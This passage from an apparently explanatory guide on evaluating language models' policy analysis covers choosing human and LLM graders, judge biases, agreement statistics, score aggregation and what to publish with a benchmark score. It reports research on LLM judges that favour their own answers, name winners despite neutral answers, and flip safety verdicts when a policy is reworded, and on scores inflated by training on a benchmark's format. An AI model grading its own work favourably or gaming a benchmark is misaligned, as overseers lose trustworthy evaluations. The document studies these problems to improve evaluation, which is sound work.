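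An evaluator can also create the omission by deleting every mention of wheelchair users from a thorough assessment, then ask the model to review what is left. This task has a definite answer, and it tests a skill that a council needs when it reviews a consultant's report.

### Effects that nobody thought to measure

New York's toll also sped up ambulance responses, an effect that earlier analyses had left out. Gioino (2026) reported the finding in *New York’s congestion pricing shaved a minute off ambulance response times*, citing *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026). The fire department had ordered ambulances to use the nearest hospital around the time the toll began, which could have distorted a simple comparison, so the researchers based theirs on the zone's boundary. They concluded that cost-benefit analyses of congestion pricing understate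 its benefits because they omit emergency response.

A grader who relied on those analyses in 2024 would probably have marked "ambulances will arrive sooner" as unsupported. The better mark would have been "plausible but not yet measured", with credit for explaining how less traffic would speed up ambulances. The grader could score the prediction when the data arrived.

The researchers could measure this effect afterwards because records of emergency calls already existed. No such record exists for a care worker who leaves her job because of the charge, and traffic counts would show only one car fewer. Scoring a prediction about her would require the council to survey care workers before the charge begins and again a year later. Without those surveys, the evaluator should report the prediction as unscored, because missing data is not evidence that she kept her job.

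## Choosing graders, handling their disagreement and checking the score

Traffic counts and surveys can show whether a forecast was right, but someone has to judge whether a memo states the shopkeepers' case fairly or explains a trade-off clearly. A transport economist, a shopkeeper and a language model could follow the same instructions and give the same memo different marks. The evaluator therefore has to decide whose marks to use for each criterion and what to do when graders disagree.

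### What each kind of grader can decide

| Grader | Can decide | Should not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Policy professionals | Whether the memo counts revenue twice, lacks a base case or proposes something the city could not run | How much road maintenance to give up for cheaper fares |
| A representative sample of residents | Whether ordinary readers understand the memo, and how many of them accept its reasoning about fairness | Whether the traffic forecast is sound |
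| Supporters and opponents of the charge | Whether the memo states their own case accurately | Whether it states the other side's case accurately |
| LLM judges | Whether a response meets a criterion that people have already settled | What the criteria and weights should be |

Graders with professional experience do not always agree. Edwards and colleagues interviewed candidates before choosing their five experts, all with experience of government policymaking, and agreement among them was still low. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Evaluative Misalignment in LLM-Supported Policy Analysis*, describe two cases from their own work, one on coding policy texts and one on summarising them, in which the human evaluators differed from each other as well as from the model. Two cases are too few to show how common such disagreement is.

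As with the list of positions, a representative sample of graders may miss small groups that the charge would affect severely, so the evaluator should add people from those groups. Supporters and opponents of the charge have a motive to mark down the other side's case.

An LLM judge is cheap and its grading doesn't suffer from fatigue, but it has no standing in the dispute over the charge. Residents who call the charge unfair are entitled to have the council consider their view, because they will have to live with the result.

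### Models that answer neutrally but pick winners

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that gives balanced answers is a safe choice of judge. It used five models and ten sets of questions on which people disagree, including 100 controversies from ProCon. Each model first answered the questions itself, with "debatable" as one of the options. It then judged short essays for and against, written by another copy of the same model. Finally, two copies debated each question and a third chose a winner or declared a tie.

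| Role | What counted as neutral | Neutral on ProCon questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Calling the question debatable | 90–99% |
| Scoring each essay separately | Giving both the same score | 18–32% |
| Comparing the two essays | Declaring a tie | 0.3–18% |
| Judging a debate | Declaring a tie | 11–64% |

Radharapu and colleagues suggest that the neutral answers may be only a facade, but the figures are weaker evidence of that than they look, because one essay may simply have been better than the other. The judges were told to consider helpfulness, accuracy and depth. Two good essays will often get slightly different scores on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average gap was only about 1.1 points. When GPT-4o scored the bare words "yes" and "no" instead of essays, it gave both the same score on 95 per cent of the ProCon questions, mainly because it rated both as useless. The share of neutral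 answers also depended on the format. GPT-4o was neutral on 94 per cent of the questions when "debatable" was an option and on 78 per cent when it was not.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Whatever the cause of their behavior, if an evaluator asks such a judge to compare a memo for the charge with one against it, the judge will almost always name a winner, and readers may take this as a verdict on the charge. This is another reason to compare only memos that reach the same conclusion, or to ask about one criterion at a time.

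To test whether a judge favours a side, an evaluator can collect ten pairs of essays by different writers, with one essay in each pair for the charge and one against. If the judge prefers the essay for the charge in nine of the ten pairs, and people who disagree about the charge rate the essays as equally good, the judge probably favours the charge.

### Judges that favour their own answers

Models are often both contestants and judges. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. For every answer they calculated

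own-answer bias = (average rank from the other judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

If the other seven judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the bias is 4 − 2 = 2 places. The bias averaged 1.22 places over all the answers, and all eight models favoured their own. It appeared with and without a rubric. Revealing the models' names reduced it by 0.09 places, so hiding names does not remove the bias.

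Yes-or-no criteria do not remove self-preference bias either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used the physicians' rubrics from HealthBench and compared each judge's verdicts with the majority vote of five models. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 overscored its own answers by between 4 and 5 points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B did so by nearly 11. The Llama 4 models showed no strong preference for their own answers. The bias was greater for criteria about communication than for criteria about following instructions. This is a concern for policy rubrics, which contain many criteria like "explains the trade-off clearly".

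Amayuelas and colleagues found that Command A rated its own pairs of political passages as even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than two other model judges, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, did. When each of those two judged its own passages, its rate was within half a percentage point of the other judges' rate.

The evidence from policy recommendations is less clear. Edwards and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Command R+ rated their own recommendations higher, but their detailed results don't consistently show this. When the models wrote without a worked example, Command R+ rated GPT-4o's recommendations slightly above its own on average. When they wrote with a worked example, GPT-4o rated Command R+'s recommendations above its own.

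Some apparent self-preference may reflect uncertainty, because a model that cannot answer a question well may also be unable to recognise that its answer is bad. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by taking questions that a judge had got wrong and replacing its answer with another model's equally wrong one. On a reading test, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own wrong answers 30 per cent of the time, but it voted for other models' wrong answers 6.5 percentage points more often. They also repeated four earlier experiments and estimate that such uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference. Their models were mostly older and smaller than those in the medical study, but that study's method does not rule out the same explanation.

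A more capable judge would help if the cause is confusion about the subject, and a judge from another company would help if it is self-preference. Policy questions without an answer key have no "equally wrong" answers to swap, but an evaluator can create some by planting the same error, such as counting the revenue twice, in memos by the judge and by another model. If the judge misses the error more often in its own memos, confusion is not the whole explanation.

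A third possibility, which matters more for policy than for medicine, is that a model prefers memos that reflect its own values. One that counts every pound equally will write memos that do so, and may then prefer such memos whoever wrote them. It would be applying its values consistently, but models that share those values would still rank higher.

### Using more than one judge

Abboud and colleagues took sensible precautions in their test on international conflicts. They used Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge and tested no other model from Anthropic. They required the judge to support each score with quotations, compared its scores with those of human annotators, and rescored everything with a judge from a different family. The two judges ranked the models consistently. They also masked the countries' names, which made little difference.

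Pombal and colleagues report that panels of judges reduce self-preference but do not remove it. Panels also do not correct a mistake that all the judges share. Khetan and Khetan chose three judges whose own political scores spanned the left-to-right range of the models they had tried, and the panel still placed a balanced response to the left of zero.

When judges disagree, someone has to read the responses. In 258 of the pairs that Amayuelas and colleagues had models grade for even-handedness, Gemini 3 Flash found unequal help and GPT-5.4-mini found none. The researchers checked 12 of these against the rubric and agreed with Gemini on 11. GPT-5.4-mini had passed pairs in which both responses were long, even when one of them rebutted the arguments it was supposed to make. The third judge, Command A, gave refusal scores that were negatively correlated with those of both others, apparently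 because it read the scale backwards, so averaging all three would have made the result worse.

### The same rules in different words

A judge's verdict should depend on what a rule means rather than on how someone phrased it. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this on judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether it broke a written safety policy. They reworded the policy by changing the syntax, substituting synonyms or moving the exceptions to the front, and three people checked that each new version meant the same. They then calculated

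excess flips = (verdicts that change after rewording) − (verdicts that change when the same prompt is run again)

The subtraction matters because judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the input stays the same. GPT-5.4-mini changed 6.8 per cent of its verdicts this way, so its excess was only 1.1 per cent. The largest excess was 10.4 per cent, for Gemini 3 Flash when the researchers changed the syntax. DeepSeek V3.2 had an excess of 9.1 per cent when they moved the exceptions to the front. GPT-5.6 Sol, the one frontier model in the test, had no excess flips, but it still gave different verdicts on 6.3 per cent of repeat runs.

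The judges did respond to changes in meaning. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32 and 71 per cent of verdicts changed, nearly all from "unsafe" to "safe". An evaluator needs to test changes in both wording and meaning, because a judge that ignored the rules would still pass the wording test.

For the congestion charge, one criterion might be "states how much road maintenance option B would give up". Rewording it as "tells the reader how much less road maintenance the city could afford under option B" should not change the verdicts. Weakening it to "mentions road maintenance" should let more memos pass. The evaluator should run this test on the actual rubric, because GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest excess of the four cheaper judges under one safety policy and the largest under another.

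Some rubric terms have no settled meaning. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that OpenAI's rubric for political bias uses terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which different political traditions understand differently. A judge could apply one reading of such a term very consistently without anyone knowing which reading it was. A criterion such as "Gives at least one reason for each of the six listed positions" is clearer, and people can object to the list.

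### Why low agreement has two readings

Suppose three supporters and three opponents of the charge each mark two answers from 1 to 5. Answer X gets 5 from every supporter and 2 from every opponent. Answer Y gets 3 from everyone.

Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement statistic from the study of online debate posts, compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. For marks like these, observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two graders' marks for the same answer. Answer X has 15 pairs of graders, of which 9 differ by 3 points, so the average is 9 × 3² ÷ 15 = 5.4. For answer Y it is 0, and the average over both answers is 2.7. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two of the 12 marks, whichever answer they belong to, which is about 2.59. Therefore

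α = 1 − 2.7 ÷ 2.59 ≈ −0.04

The graders within each group agree completely, but the panel looks useless because its overall agreement is no better than chance. The same six marks for answer X could instead have come from different people.

| Supporters' marks for X | Opponents' marks for X | α, everyone | α, supporters | α, opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 2 | −0.04 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 5, 2, 2 | −0.04 | 0 | −0.25 |

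The overall figure is the same in both rows. In the first row, the two groups want different things from an answer, and clearer instructions would not help. In the second, people who agree about the charge still give different marks, so the criterion may be vague or the graders careless. In that case, the evaluator should rewrite the criterion and train the graders again.

To tell these cases apart, the evaluator has to ask graders for their position before they start and calculate alpha within each group. The groups may not be the obvious ones, since drivers might disagree with bus passengers more sharply than supporters do with opponents. A real test also needs far more than two answers. Alpha can be low simply because all the answers are about equally good, which leaves few differences in quality for graders to agree on.

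### Combining marks when nobody is wrong

Before combining any marks, the evaluator should ask the opponents why they gave answer X a 2. If they noticed that it left out the new railway line, they have found an error, and the supporters' marks should come down too. If the answer misquotes the by-law, the marks should not be averaged, because five graders who have not read the by-law would outweigh the one who has and is right.

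If the opponents instead found no errors but think answer X gives too little weight to people who must drive, the ranking of X and Y depends on the rule for combining marks.

| Rule | X | Y | Prefers | Value choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all marks | 3.5 | 3 | X | One group's satisfaction can make up for another's dissatisfaction |
| Lowest group mean | 2 | 3 | Y | The least satisfied group decides, whatever its size |
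| Share of marks that are 4 or 5 | 50% | 0% | X | Enthusiasm counts, and it does not matter how much the others dislike the answer |
| Share of marks that are 3 or more | 50% | 100% | Y | Acceptability counts, and enthusiasm adds nothing |

The mean also depends on who is on the panel. If p is the share of supporters, answer X has a mean of

5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p

which is higher than 3 only if more than a third of the panel supports the charge. An evaluator who recruits mostly from a cycling group will prefer X, and one who recruits mostly from the chamber of commerce may prefer Y, without either of them changing the rule. Weighting each group by its share of the city's population removes this accident, but it also means that a minority's objections count for less because it is a minority.

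Using the lowest group mean as the score protects small groups but can reward bland answers. Answer Y might have earned its 3s by saying very little. The rule also gives great power to whoever defines the groups, because five people who dislike every memo would set every score if they were counted as a group.

Reporting each group's scores separately, as in "X: supporters 5, opponents 2; Y: supporters 3, opponents 3", avoids making this choice silently. A council that wants a memo to open a public meeting might choose Y, while a campaign group might choose X. The evaluator still chooses which groups to report and should explain why. If a leaderboard needs a single ranking, the evaluator should state the rule used and whether another rule would change the order.

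### Checking that the score measures policy analysis

Even a panel in full agreement may be measuring the wrong thing. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, cite a review of 445 benchmarks that found widespread failures of construct validity. They propose treating any observed result as the sum of three parts:

observed result = ability + effect of the method + random error

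The method includes the wording, the language and the judge. The evaluator measures its effect by changing the method while testing the same ability.

**Wording and language.** The evaluator should vary the wording and language for every score, not only for even-handedness. Amayuelas and colleagues measured how much such changes shifted model writing on their scale for neutral passages. Swapping one neutral phrase for another, such as "about" for "regarding", shifted it by 0.163, changing the language by 0.284, and changing the model by only 0.085.

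**Rubric weights.** Suppose model P scores 90 for accuracy, 80 for argument and 40 for coverage, and model Q scores 80, 75 and 70. With equal weights, Q leads by 75 to 70. If coverage gets less than 20 per cent of the weight and the other two share the rest equally, P leads. Readers who consider coverage minor need to know that the ranking depends on its weight.

Some rankings hold up much better when the weights change. Weng and colleagues combined three measures of a judge's reliability with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which they acknowledge are their own choice. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.70 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.54. If the second and third measures had equal weights, the order would reverse only if the first, excess flips, got more than about 85 per cent of the total. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on one measure, the share of its changed verdicts that came from rewording the policy on clear cases.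 Rewording changed no more of its verdicts than running the same prompt again did, so the zero may reflect ordinary randomness. Changing the weights cannot reveal a fault like this, so someone also has to examine the measures themselves.

Two tests of the same ability should rank models similarly, but a bias against change can make them disagree. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, nine models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums. Two of them voted no on 83 to 94 per cent, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals, which suggests a bias against change rather than against the left or the right. An evaluator who only asks whether cities should introduce policies would mistake this bias for a political view. To check for it, the evaluator can ask both whether a city should introduce a congestion charge and whether a city that already has one should abolish it,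 since a model with this bias will say no to both.

Amayuelas and colleagues found that models whose neutral writing varied less between languages also tended to be more even-handed. The correlation between language effects and even-handedness was −0.65. With only 11 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.90 to −0.08, so the link could be strong or very weak.

**Measures that should not agree.** Scores for different abilities should not correlate just because the same judge gave them. Suppose people and an LLM judge each score 30 models for coverage and argument, and the scores have these correlations.

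| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Coverage, by people and by the LLM judge | 0.45 |
| Coverage and argument, both by the LLM judge | 0.90 |
| Coverage and argument, both by people | 0.40 |

The judge's coverage score correlates more strongly with its own argument score than with the human graders' coverage score, so both of the judge's scores probably reflect its general impression of each memo. Psychologists use a larger version of this table, called a multi-trait multi-method matrix, to find such problems.

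**Training on the format.** The jump in POLIS-Bench accuracy after fine-tuning is a reason to measure how much of a score comes from knowing the expected style. The evaluator can give a model ten worked examples in the benchmark's format on an unrelated subject, such as library opening hours, and see how far its score rises. Because the examples contain nothing about transport, any gain comes from the format. The evaluator can also train a model on half the benchmark, then ask it for ordinary memos in plain words and have people mark them. If its benchmark score rises by 30 points but its memos are no better, the score mostly reflects practice on the benchmark.

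### What to publish with the score

Weng and colleagues suggest that every benchmark publish a "Judge Card" listing the judge's exact version, the date, the number of runs and the results of each reliability test. They also show that missing results belong on the card, because the way these are counted can change the flip rate. Their program could not read 153 of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts on reworded policies. The excess flip rate was 7.6 per cent when these were left out and 26.6 per cent when each was counted as a changed verdict.

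A policy benchmark needs a longer card because it also depends on people's values. This card is for an invented test on the congestion charge and similar proposals.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 40 requests about eight local transport proposals, in three wordings each, in English and Welsh |
| Criteria | The full rubric, the names of its writers, and what they disagreed about |
| Weights | Equal; the top two models swap places if coverage counts for less than 20 per cent |
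| Human graders | Six transport analysts for the factual criteria; 30 supporters and 30 opponents for the rest, with how they were recruited |
| LLM judge | Exact version, prompt, settings, date and number of runs, and any tested models from the same company |
| Results by group | Supporters 3.9, opponents 3.1 |
| Rule for the single score | Mean of the two group means; the lowest group mean would put a different model first |
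| Agreement | α of 0.30 overall, 0.65 among supporters and 0.61 among opponents |
| Stability | 6 per cent of verdicts changed on a repeat run and 8 per cent after rewording |
| Missing results | Four refusals, scored as zero; nine unreadable verdicts, left out, with the score if all nine had been failures |
| Margin of error | Plus or minus 0.2, so the top three models are tied |
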